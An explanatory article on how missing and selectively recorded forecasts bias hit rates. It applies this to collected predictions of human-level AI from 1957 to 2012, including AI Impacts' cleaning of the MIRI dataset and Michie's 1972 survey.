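# Missing forecasts and the track record of AI prediction

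## How forecasts go missing and what that does to a hit rate

A track record is a forecaster's past forecasts compared with what happened. Groups, such as AI researchers of the 1960s or the users of a forecasting website, have track records too. The usual summary is the hit rate, which is the number of correct forecasts divided by the number of all forecasts counted (the denominator). Correct forecasts are fairly easy to find because people who were right tend to mention it, so most of the difficulty is in determining the denominator.

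Many arguments about artificial intelligence depend on AI timelines, which are forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive (roughly, AI that can do what an adult human mind can do, though definitions differ). Nobody can check today whether a forecast for 2040 is right, so people look at how earlier forecasters did. Some conclude that AI forecasters always expect too much too soon, others that progress is repeatedly faster than forecasters expect. Both conclusions depend on which old forecasts were collected and which are missing.

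Even when no forecasts are missing, a hit rate depends on which ones are counted in the denominator. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked the research firm Arb to score the predictions of three science fiction writers. Karnofsky reports in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that Arb judged 23 of Isaac Asimov's long-range predictions correct, 29 incorrect and 14 ambiguous. The ambiguous predictions are on record but lack a clear resolution, which is the decision on how a forecast turned out. Asimov's hit rate is 44% if they are excluded and 35% if they are counted as incorrect.

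The common measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

### Six ways a forecast drops out

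- Never made: nobody considers the question in time. A family never asks whether the old boiler will last the winter, and it fails in January.
- Never recorded: someone makes the forecast aloud and nobody writes it down. A man in a pub says the home side will lose, and by Monday his friends disagree about what he said.
- Kept private: the forecast exists, but only a few people know of it. An employee expects her firm to fold within the year and tells her husband.
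- Not yet resolved: the date has not come, or the event has not happened yet and still might. An uncle announces that his nine-year-old niece will be a surgeon. (Statisticians speak of right-censoring when all they know of an event's date is that it lies later than the day of scoring.)
- Lost or deleted: the forecast was on record and has gone. A guest posts on the wedding day that the marriage won't last a year, and takes the post down on the first anniversary.
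- Withdrawn: the forecaster takes it back before the outcome is known. A builder promises the kitchen for June and says in April that he no longer stands by June. Whether the June promise still counts against him is a question on which reasonable customers differ.

A forecast that nobody made cannot be right or wrong, so it does not change a hit rate. It still matters, because an event that happens without anyone having forecast it is a miss, and a hit rate does not count misses.

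Some forecasts survive but are too vague to score. For *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, looked for the track record of forecasts reaching ten or more years ahead. One of his examples is a 1964 prediction that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. The prediction did not define "reliable", so no one can score it. For a hit rate, such a forecast is much the same as an unresolved one, except that waiting does not help. Muehlhauser also found that, as far as he could tell, the people who produced even the best-known long-range studies he had seen never checked their own forecasts.

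### The retention formula

Missing forecasts bias a hit rate only when right and wrong forecasts disappear at different rates. If a fire destroys half of the right forecasts and half of the wrong ones, the hit rate of the remaining forecasts is the same on average, but noisier.

Suppose a forecaster has made N forecasts and a share h of them is right. Let r₁ be the retention rate of the right forecasts, that is, the chance that a right forecast is still on record when someone comes to score it, and let r₀ be the retention rate of the wrong ones. The scorer will find, on average, N·h·r₁ right forecasts and N·(1−h)·r₀ wrong ones. N cancels, which leaves:

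recorded hit rate = h·r₁ / (h·r₁ + (1−h)·r₀)

The same thing is easier to use as odds, meaning right forecasts per wrong forecast:

recorded odds = true odds × (r₁ / r₀)

So only the ratio of the two retention rates matters. Because N has dropped out, someone who gathers ten times as many forecasts from equally biased sources will get the same wrong answer and probably trust it more.

Take 100 forecasts, of which 30 came true. The table gives the record under three assumptions about what people kept.

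| | Right forecasts on record | Wrong forecasts on record | Recorded hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything kept | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| r₁ = 0.9, r₀ = 0.3 | 27 | 21 | 27 of 48, or 56% |
| r₁ = 0.3, r₀ = 0.9 | 9 | 63 | 9 of 72, or 12.5% |

Missing forecasts can make a mediocre forecaster look fairly good or hopeless, even if nobody alters a forecast. A scorer has to work backwards from the surviving forecasts to the true hit rate. Suppose she has 48 forecasts, 27 of them right, and doesn't know whether right or wrong forecasts were more likely to survive. If both were equally likely to survive, the true hit rate is 56%. If right forecasts were three times as likely to survive, it is 30%, and if wrong forecasts were three times as likely, it is about 79%. She can't tell which from the 48 forecasts alone, but she may be able to put bounds on the true hit rate if she knows how many are missing.

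Missing forecasts can also distort the record of a forecaster who states probabilities. If she says 80% ten times and five of the events happen, her Brier score is 0.34, worse than if she had said 50% every time. If four of the five failed forecasts go missing, her score falls to 0.14, which looks like skill.

Researchers can rarely calculate both retention rates, because they need a full list drawn up before the outcomes were known. Medicine has such a list because drug companies must register in advance every trial they intend to use for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so unpublished trials remain traceable. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* follows 105 antidepressant trials through to publication. The FDA considered 53 of them positive and 52 negative or questionable. Of the positive trials, 52 (98%) were published,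 compared with 25 (48%) of the others. The arithmetic for forecasts also applies to these trials, with "positive" in place of "right". The true odds were about even and the retention ratio was about 2, so selective publication alone would have left about two positive trials in the journals for each negative one. But ten of the 25 negative trials were also published as positive, in papers that left out unfavourable outcomes or switched which outcome was the main one. This raised the apparent success rate to 62 of 77, or 81%, against 50% in the full list. Publication bias is the general tendency for some results or views to be published more often than others, whatever their merit.

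Epidemiologists use a similar correction for patients who never enter a study. *Quantifying selection bias due to unobserved patients in pharmacoepidemiologic studies*, a paper on severe COVID-19, divides the observed result by a ratio of selection probabilities. The ratio uses four probabilities because the paper compares two groups of patients, while a hit rate needs only two. When researchers cannot measure these probabilities, they can try a range of plausible values, including the best and worst cases, and see how much the result changes, which will usually be the most anyone can do with forecasts.

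Which way does the ratio go? The best-known answer is that people remember the successes. The mathematician John Allen Paulos called this the Jeane Dixon effect, as St. Louis Public Radio's *Just how good are the odds-makers?* (2010) recounts. Dixon was an American astrologer who said in 1956 that a Democrat would win the 1960 presidential election and would be assassinated or die in office. After the murder of John F. Kennedy that forecast made her famous, and her less successful ones faded. The journalist Dan Gardner tells a similar story about a more serious person, the economist Nouriel Roubini, whose fame rests on having foreseen the crash of 2008. According to Gardner, in *What we can learn from Paul the octopus*, every interviewer brings up that call, and none mentions that Roubini had also called for an American recession in 2004, 2005, 2006 and 2007. By Gardner's count that makes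 one recession call in five correct, while public memory has kept one out of one. (Gardner does not think that Roubini merely got lucky. He thinks him a smart man and no oracle.)

But spectacular failures are memorable too, and some people have a reason to collect them. Muehlhauser found that most arguments about long-range forecasting are anecdotal. People list a few old forecasts that now look prescient or a few that went badly wrong, depending on whether they think such forecasting can be done. Both lists can come from the same set of forecasts. The retention ratio therefore depends at least as much on who keeps the list as on who made the forecasts. Missing forecasts don't always make a forecaster's record look better, so their effect has to be checked case by case.

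Karnofsky tried to get the ratio near 1. He was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who had asked how good past thinkers were at prediction and warned against selecting people who became famous for being right. Karnofsky chose Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they were famous for their fiction, and Arb took predictions only from their nonfiction. Excluding ambiguous cases, the hit rates were 44% for Asimov, 47% for Clarke and 32% for Heinlein. Arb's files cover about a third of the three writers' nonfiction. The gap matters little if the other two thirds are missing for reasons unrelated to accuracy. But editors may have reprinted the essays that had aged well, and those may have been easier to find in digital form, in which case even these hit rates are somewhat too high.

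### Misses, false alarms and Finley's tornadoes

A hit rate covers only the forecasts that somebody made. Including the events that nobody forecast requires a table with two rows, for whether someone forecast the event, and two columns, for whether it happened. The four cells are hits (forecast and happened), false alarms (forecast but did not happen), misses (happened but not forecast) and correct negatives (neither forecast nor happened).

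The standard example is from 1884. That spring Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps ran an experiment in which he marked each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States, normally twice a day, as favourable or unfavourable to tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools his results for March, April and May:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
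| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 misses | 2,680 correct negatives | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley measured himself by the share of all forecasts that were correct, which was 2,708 of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that a person who had said "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. The top row shows why. Changing all 100 of Finley's tornado forecasts to "no tornado" would lose him 28 correct answers and gain him 72. *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) quotes a letter in *Science* from that August that made the same point about what "an ignoramus in tornado studies" could achieve.

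Finley did have real skill, however. Tornadoes occurred on 51 of 2,803 occasions, so 100 tornado forecasts made at random would have produced about 1.8 hits on average. He had 28, about 15 times as many, as Ebert and Milne note. Accuracy in this sense hid his skill and ranked his forecasts below ones that required none. It does this whenever the event is rare, because correct negatives make up most of the score.

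Gilbert's first remedy was to leave the correct negatives out. He divided the hits by all occasions on which a tornado was either forecast or observed:

28 / (28 + 72 + 23) = 28 / 123 = 0.228

CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* reports that forecasters correctly predicted 23% of the tornado events "that were either forecast or observed". Meteorologists now call this measure the threat score or critical success index.

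The threat score is useful where nobody can count the correct negatives, which is common. Glahn (2005) remarks that the table for official tornado warnings is incomplete for this reason. For AI the cell hardly makes sense, because there is no sensible way to count the things that AI systems did not do in 2015 and that nobody had said they would do. But without the correct negatives one cannot work out how many hits to expect by chance, and Ebert and Milne object that this makes it doubtful at best whether anyone can judge a forecaster to be better than chance. For rare and severe events they prefer a score that C. S. Peirce proposed in November 1884, which works well when all four cells are known. It takes the share of tornadoes that the forecaster predicted (28 of 51) and subtracts the share of occasions without a tornado on which he raised a false alarm (72 of 2,752), which gives Finley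 0.523.

The threat score is calculated from hits, misses and false alarms. Leaving out Finley's 72 false alarms raises his score from 28 of 123 (23%) to 28 of 51 (55%). Meteorologists often use "hit rate" for this second figure, the share of events that were forecast, and Ebert and Milne record the same term for plain accuracy. In the sense defined at the start, as a share of forecasts made, Finley's hit rate is 28% for his tornado forecasts and 96.6% for all his forecasts. A high hit rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what was in the denominator.

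One familiar kind of evidence about AI is a list of surprises, things that AI systems could do earlier than people had expected or that hardly anyone had expected at all. Even if every entry is accurate, such a list contains only misses. It leaves out the false alarms, the developments that someone forecast and that never came, so it makes forecasters look too cautious. The same selection would distort Finley's record. A list of the 23 occasions on which a tornado struck without a forecast would make him look timid, although he forecast tornadoes about twice as often as they occurred. If the list instead held only the 72 tornadoes he forecast that never came, he would look like an alarmist with no skill. Judging which way he erred requires both lists and his 28 hits.

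Finley's table also has a gap in its outcomes. He counted a tornado forecast as correct only if the path of a funnel cloud lay clearly within the district during the forecast hours, and he warned that his 800 or so reporting stations were too few to cover the territory. Some forecasts he counted as false alarms may have been correct, and some he counted as correct negatives may have been misses, because nobody saw the tornado. AI forecasts have a similar problem when the event takes place inside a company and outsiders learn of it late.

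### The stock-tip letters

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that remain visible. Van Maanen's *Letters from a clairvoyant* retells a clear example, a swindle described in Paulos's book *Innumeracy*. A self-styled investment adviser writes to 32,000 people, telling half of them that a certain stock will rise and the other half that it will fall. He then drops the people who got the wrong prediction and does the same with the rest. After six rounds, 500 people have received six correct predictions in a row. He asks each of them for $500 for the seventh, and if they all pay, he collects $250,000.

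Over the six rounds, the adviser sends 63,000 letters, half of which are right. The 500 survivors received 3,000 of those letters, all of them right. In the formula, r₀ is zero for the survivors because they see none of the wrong letters, so the recorded hit rate is 100% for any h above zero. Even if the adviser were right far less often than a coin flip, his remaining customers would still see a perfect record. Their arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out the other 60,000 letters, which they never saw.

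It is unclear whether anyone ever ran the scheme. In Scientific American's *The Perils of “Survivorship Bias”*, the behavioural scientist Sendhil Mullainathan tells a version with 10,000 recipients and says it really happened, in the 1940s or perhaps the 1930s. Van Maanen searched for the origin, and the earliest version he found was a short story by Antony Ferry in the April 1954 issue of the Canadian magazine *Maclean's*. Alfred Hitchcock's television series adapted the story in 1957.

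The same effect can occur without fraud when many people make forecasts and the public hears afterwards from the ones who did well. Gardner's example is the fund manager Bill Miller, who beat the S&P 500 share index 15 years in a row. Admirers calculated that the odds of Miller doing this by luck were tiny and concluded that it must be skill. The physicist Leonard Mlodinow instead calculated the chance that at least one of the many fund managers would have such a run by luck at some point in 40 years, and on conservative assumptions got almost three in four. Miller's own record was complete, but the other managers' records were missing. Assessing a famous forecaster may therefore require a full list of the people who made forecasts as well as a full list of the forecaster's own predictions.

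## Collected predictions of human-level AI, 1957 to 2012

Nobody has a full list of the people who made forecasts about AI. The closest thing to one for the decades up to 2012 is a collection commissioned by the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI, the oldest from the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

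### What the 2012 paper found

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used the 95 dated entries to examine whether anyone is good at predicting human-level AI. The predictions came in many forms, so Stuart Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year a predictor gave a 50% probability, or the median date from a group of experts. A phrase like "within thirty years" can mean a range or an end date, so he had to use his judgement. When Armstrong released the spreadsheet, he invited readers to make their own estimates. He also noted that one entry was his own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he no longer stood by.

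The paper had three main findings. Predictors most often put AI 15 to 25 years ahead of the time of writing. Experts did this about as often as non-experts: 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert ones (39%) fell 16 to 25 years out. And both groups looked much like the 15 predictions that had already failed, from which Armstrong and Sotala inferred that recent predictions probably suffer from the same errors as the old ones. (They also tested the idea that people predict AI for about the end of their own lives. Only 12 of 55 predictions came within five years of that point, so they rejected it.)

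Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for whether a predictor was an expert. One of the eight columns recording how people had arrived at their predictions was called "expert authority". Of the entries, 62 had that label and 33 did not, which matched the numbers of experts and non-experts in their paper. The label seems to have meant that the predictor relied on expert intuition, their own or somebody else's, without further reasons. An AI researcher who gave an argument therefore counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who quoted researchers counted as an expert. Five people, among them the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the mathematician I. J. Good, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

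Armstrong also sorted the predictors by field. The share who predicted AI 10 to 25 years away was 54% among researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with the breadth of a human mind), 27% among other AI researchers, 47% among futurists and 13% among everyone else. He thought every group but the last still favored 10 to 25 years, though he called the data "incredibly sparse".

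The argument from failed predictions has a different fault, which *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains with an invented example. The piece is from AI Impacts, a research project on the timing and effects of advanced AI, where Katja Grace, who found the spreadsheet error, works. In the example, three people make predictions in 1980, three in 1990 and three in 2000, and each time one predicts AI in ten years, one in twenty and one in thirty. If AI has not arrived by the end of 2010, all three predictions from 1980 have failed, along with two from 1990 and one from 2000. Three of these six failures are ten-year predictions, two are twenty-year predictions and one is a thirty-year prediction. The failed predictions are shorter on average than the full set, even though people predicted the same way each time, because right-censoring again excludes the longer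 predictions that have not come due. So if failed predictions do resemble the full set, as Armstrong and Sotala found, later predictors must have behaved differently from earlier ones, which is roughly the opposite of what they concluded.

### From 95 entries to 65

AI Impacts went through the collection in 2015 and cut it from 95 entries to 65. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the deletions were mainly of five kinds:

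- results of large surveys that the collection had entered as if they were one person's prediction;
- the same prediction taken from two different sources;
- repeat predictions by one person less than ten years apart;
- data that someone appeared to have gathered in a biased way, where AI Impacts could not correct the bias;
- entries that did not seem to be about general AI.

AI Impacts also added a few predictions that the collectors had missed. It kept the deleted entries on a separate sheet, with reasons for most of the deletions, so anyone who disagrees can put them back.

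On Armstrong's single-year reading, the median prediction was 2030 both before and after the cleaning, while the mean moved from 2040 to 2046. The mean matters little because a few very distant dates dominate it. One entry like Armstrong's own 2207 raises the mean of 65 predictions by two or three years and hardly affects the median.

AI Impacts also interpreted the predictions another way, looking for two dates in each statement: the earliest year by which it implied AI was more likely than not, and the latest year by which it implied AI was less likely than not. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both. "AI will not be here by 2080" gives 2080 for the less-likely date and nothing for the other. The median more-likely date was 2037, and the median less-likely date was 2033. Both methods can mislead. Armstrong's midpoint rule may put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years"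 fifty years apart, which the speakers probably didn't intend. AI Impacts' rule records 2060 for a person who answers a question about 2060, even if they expect AI by 2020.

Removing almost a third of the entries changed the median little, which is somewhat reassuring. The duplicates and stray surveys evidently had not skewed it much. But cleaning the data cannot show where the median would be if the collection also included predictions that nobody published or that the collectors never found.

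### Why early dates are more likely to be on record

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons to expect any such collection to overrepresent people who think AI is near.

People tend not to state the obvious. More web pages contain the phrase "homeopathy works" than "homeopathy doesn't work", though most people probably don't believe it works. Books and articles about the future are supposed to surprise their readers, and someone with the usual view of AI has little reason to write it down. This favours both very early and very late dates, so on its own it could also produce too many predictions of AI in the year 3000, or never.

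Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more cause for concern than someone who expects it in a hundred, so they will probably talk about it more. Publishers also prefer more alarming books.

Collectors also overlook reverse predictions, which state that something will not have happened by a given date, although these can be right or wrong like any other forecast. For example, Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a computer will have passed the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. The original collection listed the bet as a prediction by Kurzweil and had no entry for Kapor. If Kapor wins, the collection will show Kurzweil's failed forecast but not Kapor's successful one.

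The collection also included several predictions of AI in 70 years, from a group of people who had apparently been asked to choose between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". The collectors recorded each "within 70 years" as a prediction of 70 years and left out the other answers. If 90 people in a group of 100 expected AI within 20 years and ten thought it would never come, the collection would gain 90 predictions of 70 years. If the numbers were reversed, it would gain ten. The median of the recorded answers would be 70 years in both cases, because whoever wrote the question chose that figure and the respondents' opinions affected only how many times it was recorded.

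A careful collector can avoid both mistakes, and AI Impacts says it has at least partly corrected them. Some reverse predictions, however, are never written down. AI Impacts imagines ten people who each write a book about the year 2050 and who each expect human-level AI in a different decade of the 21st century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, because it is part of the world they are describing, but those who expect it later will probably describe 2050 without mentioning it.

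If each author's date is placed in the middle of a decade, the ten dates are 2005, 2015 and so on up to 2095, and their median is 2050. Only the five authors with dates from 2005 to 2045 mention AI, and their median is 2025. A collector who reads all ten books and copies every prediction correctly will still get a median that is 25 years too early. If the books had been about 2080, eight authors would have mentioned AI and the median would have been 2040, only ten years too early. The error therefore depends on which year the books are about, a choice that has nothing to do with AI.

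Missing forecasts also distort hit rates. If each author's view is treated as a forecast of whether AI will exist by 2050, five say yes and five say no, so half of them will be right whatever happens. But the record contains only the five who said yes, so the recorded hit rate will be 100% if AI has arrived by 2050 and 0% if it hasn't. Neither figure is a good measure of the ten authors' accuracy as a group. The dates predicted in the 1950s and 1960s have passed without AI arriving, so this kind of gap makes the forecasters of that period look worse than they were.

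### Public statements compared with surveys

A survey should suffer less from most of these problems. People usually agree to take part before they see the questions, and then answer whether or not they have anything exciting to say. Answering takes little effort, and because surveys are usually anonymous, they are of little use to someone who wants to promote a view. Readers can also check whether the surveyors counted "not by then" answers. AI Impacts therefore used the gap between surveys and public statements as a rough measure of publication bias.

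It matched each of seven surveys with people of a similar kind in the collection. AGI-09 and AI@50 are surveys of people at two conferences, FHI is the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and the other surveys are named after the people who ran them. The years are median estimates of when AI becomes more likely than not.

| Survey | Difference in years | Survey median | Median of public statements | Whose statements |
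|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge | +23 | 2085 | 2062 | other predictors |
| Kruel, AI researchers | +11 | 2062 | 2051 | AI researchers |
| AGI-09 | +7 | 2040 | 2033 | AGI researchers |
| AI@50 | within range | 2056 | 2051 to 2062 | AI researchers and others |
| Klein | within range | 2050 | 2030 to 2062 | futurists and others |
| FHI | within range | 2050 | 2033 to 2062 | AGI researchers and others |
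| Kruel, AGI researchers | −2 | 2031 | 2033 | AGI researchers |

Three surveys gave clearly later dates than the statements, and four gave about the same dates. AI Impacts describes the difference as "on the order of a decade", but on its page about publication bias it says less than a decade.

The gap is in the expected direction, but the evidence for its size is thin. The FHI, Klein and AI@50 rows each compare one date with a range of 11 to 32 years, so their results could hardly have been different. Alexander Kruel's interviews are also in the collection, so the two Kruel rows partly compare the interviews with themselves. Of the two remaining rows, AGI-09 and Bainbridge, the Bainbridge row uses 2062 as the median for "other" predictors, while AI Impacts elsewhere gives 2101 for those since 2000 and doesn't explain the difference. With 2101, the row would read −16 and the survey would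 be earlier than the statements. On the other hand, the real gap may be larger than the table suggests, because survey respondents often give the year they consider the midpoint, whereas a public statement may concern some later year that happened to come up. AI Impacts presents the result as a ballpark figure, and it seems accurate to within a few years at best.

### Optimists who become researchers

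Another bias affects both surveys and statements. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that a person's view of AI timelines depends partly on knowledge of AI and partly on other things, such as general optimism. People who believe AI will advance quickly are more likely to choose it as a career, and AI researchers who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to go into AGI. Experts would therefore be an optimistic group even if their training had taught them nothing about when human-level AI will arrive.

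The differences between groups in the collection fit this account. For predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 among 13 AGI researchers and 2051 among 16 other AI researchers. The median was 2030 among six futurists and 2101 among six people outside these groups.

Selection into a field biases a collection only if some fields contribute out of proportion to their size. Here, people who expect AI soon contribute far more than their share. AGI researchers are a small part of AI research, but they supplied almost as many of these predictions as all other AI researchers together. Surveys have the same problem. About 80% of those that AI Impacts had recorded were aimed at AI or AGI researchers, and around half of these were aimed at AGI researchers.

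AI Impacts takes the gaps between the groups as a rough upper limit on the bias, which gives about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else. It suspects that predictions taken together are too early by "roughly decades". This estimate is much larger than the one for publication bias, but less secure, because expertise would produce the same pattern. People who work on AGI may know things about its prospects that other AI researchers don't, and AI researchers presumably know more than the general public. In that case the early dates are better informed, and adjusting them for bias would discard information. The groups would also differ if people became prone to wishful thinking after joining the field, or if they underestimated how long their own projects would take. Separating selection from expertise would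 require knowing what researchers expected before they entered the field, which the collection doesn't record.

### Who was in the collection

Luke Muehlhauser had helped to commission the original collection. In a later review of past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) sorted AI Impacts' 65 entries by who had made them. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971. Another 18 came from a close circle of futurists who had met in the 1990s, largely on mailing lists devoted to transhumanism and the idea of a technological singularity. Kruel's interviews of 2011 and 2012 supplied 23. Together these are 46 of 65 predictions, or about 70%. (Muehlhauser counts a further 29 as "other", which would bring the total to 75. If the rest of the figures are right, the number should be 19.)

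Kruel interviewed a varied group, including a Fields medallist and a historian, but he asked them all roughly the same questions within two years, so Muehlhauser was tempted to treat the interviews as a survey. The futurists knew one another, so their predictions are hardly independent.

The collectors also worked for MIRI, an organisation inside this circle. MIRI had created the website LessWrong, where most of Kruel's interviews appeared, and one of its founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was active on the futurists' mailing lists. Muehlhauser thinks most of the 65 predictions were probably in the collection because they were easy for these people to find. If the collectors had moved among machine learning researchers instead, they might have found a rather different set. While reading for his review, Muehlhauser came across several qualifying predictions that were not in the collection. He also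 often found that later accounts of a prediction differed from the original, and the collectors had assembled much of the data without access to the originals.

This gap differs from the ones AI Impacts describes. A machine learning researcher could have published a clear, dated forecast in a 1995 conference volume, and it could still be missing from the collection because nobody on the project had heard of it. It is hard to know whether such omissions skew the collected dates earlier or later. Muehlhauser himself advises against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in the collection.

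### The early optimists in context

The best-known story about AI forecasting is that the field's founders promised thinking machines within a couple of decades and were badly wrong. This story rests on a few quotations, which Muehlhauser read in their original sources.

Herbert Simon, who took part in much of the earliest AI work, made two of the predictions. In a 1957 talk he said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that in a "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for this, but he predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and a computer would write music that critics found beautiful. In 1960 he made the prediction that people quote most often, that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do".

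The sentence comes from a passage on how people and machines would divide up work. Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which they had the greatest comparative advantage, including some manual work, operating earth-moving equipment, some problems that can't be reduced to a routine, and services that depend on face-to-face contact. Muehlhauser concludes that it isn't clear whether Simon meant human-level AI. That may be a little generous. People can keep jobs that machines are able to do, just as a surgeon who types faster than her secretary still does better to leave the typing to him. Comparative advantage explains why Simon did not expect mass unemployment in 1980, but he still made a claim about what machines would be capable of, and in 1980 that claim was false. Still, a reader who sees the sentence out of context will think Simon's forecast was more extravagant than it was.

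A prediction attributed to Marvin Minsky is harder to list because he denied making it. In a 1970 *Life* article about Shakey, a robot at Stanford, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away, and that it would reach genius level within months of that. Minsky denied the quotation at once and wrote a long rebuttal. Years later he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent much time with Darrach for the article, complained of invented quotations and of demonstrations that had never taken place. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and described the machine as ready to explore the moon on its own for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

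None of this proves that Minsky never said it. In the 1990s he recalled having shared his colleague John McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take anything from four to four hundred years, but the earliest evidence Muehlhauser could find of Minsky saying so dates from 1981. Minsky was certainly an optimist. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and in 1967 he expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be "substantially solved" within a generation. Both forecasts are more cautious than three to eight years. The original collection still listed Darrach's article under "expert authority". Whereas missing forecasts reduce the number counted, this entry may have added one that nobody made. A false entry like that lowers the hit rate of the 1960s experts just as a missing success would.

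I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a codebreaker, is the best documented of the three because he kept giving dates. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain, if anyone built one in the next hundred years, would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a date between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any human at every intellectual activity, would exist before the end of the century. By 1970 his guess was 1994, give or take ten years.

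All of these dates have passed. Good's predictions count as four failures or one, depending on the counting rule. AI Impacts' rule against repeat predictions within ten years would leave at most two, from 1959 and 1970. Over those 11 years, his central date became about 15 years later, moving from 1979 to 1994, so he was learning, but not fast enough. A list that kept only his 1962 prediction would not show this change.

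### The people who gave no date

Most early AI papers contain no prediction of when human-level AI would arrive. Muehlhauser suggests that many of their authors may have been more sceptical than Simon and Minsky but had less reason to write about it. He found two good examples of such sceptics in a 1961 panel discussion. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought that tasks such as pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer, and that designing it could require "very penetrating insights". Two years later he wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, listened to McCarthy and Minsky argue for faster progress and said he was not at all converted. He answered Minsky's bets on what computers would eventually do by asking how long he would have to wait and whether he would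 live that long.

Shannon and Pierce were right, on any reasonable reading, but neither named a year, so their remarks, including Shannon's reverse prediction, can't appear in a collection of predicted dates for AI's arrival. Simon's prediction can, because it specified twenty years.

Six predictions from before 1980 remained after AI Impacts cleaned the collection. All six put AI less than 30 years ahead, and the median for the whole collection was 30 years. If early predictors had been no different from later ones, each would have had an even chance of falling below the median, and the chance of all six doing so would have been one in 64. So these six were probably not typical of the whole collection. They may not have been typical of computer scientists at the time either.

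### Michie's survey of 1972

There is one early source that doesn't depend on who chose to speak up. In June 1972 Donald Michie, who ran the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh, held a conference on the social implications of AI at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, a history based on the conference archives, recounts that he gave the participants a questionnaire on the first day and again on the last. One question asked when machines would have about the intelligence of an adult human. Michie then put the same questionnaire to a larger group of British and American computer scientists and published the results in 1973. (AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, which appeared before Powell's article, left open whether he had run the survey himself.)

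Michie, Powell and AI Impacts' page on the survey all give the number of people as 67. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63, as does AI Impacts' page on historical predictions. Perhaps four people skipped the question on dates. The answers, as Muehlhauser reports them, were:

| Computers with adult human intelligence in | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
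| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

Grace takes the median answer to be 50 years, further out than in almost all the surveys since. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because there seem to have been only five options, with none between 20 and 50 years. As she says, people who thought 35 may have ticked 50. If the middle group's real expectations were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median would be about 42. Either way, the researchers of 1972 were not noticeably more optimistic than those of later decades, and were less optimistic than the six people in the collection.

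The original collection included this survey but treated the whole group as a single predictor. It also accidentally counted the survey twice, once from Michie's publication and once from a paper by Firschein and Coles that reported the same results. More than sixty people therefore counted as two predictions, and because only the median was recorded, the collection did not show that 42% had said "later than 50 years". Grace found only 11 other predictions from before 1980 in the data. The survey's respondents outnumber these by more than five to one, and she concludes that if the two sources disagree, the people who made public statements were the outliers.

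This evidence is limited because the survey dates from 1972, about 15 years after Simon's talk. Grace allows that researchers may have been extremely optimistic in the very early days, and no survey from 1960 exists to check this. According to Muehlhauser's histories, most AI researchers had begun to see how hard the problem was by the early to mid-1970s, so Michie may have surveyed the field just as it was becoming less optimistic.

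In January 2015, Grace could point out that almost three quarters of the survey's answers had not failed, since only the 27% who had said 20 years or less were clearly wrong. The 50-year mark passed in 2022 without a machine that most people would have called the equal of an adult human, so the next 32% were wrong as well. In total, about 59% of the respondents were too early, and the other 42% correctly said that it would take more than 50 years. The majority were too optimistic, as in the familiar story, but all six of the public statements were too early, and judging the period by those alone would miss the two in five computer scientists who were right.

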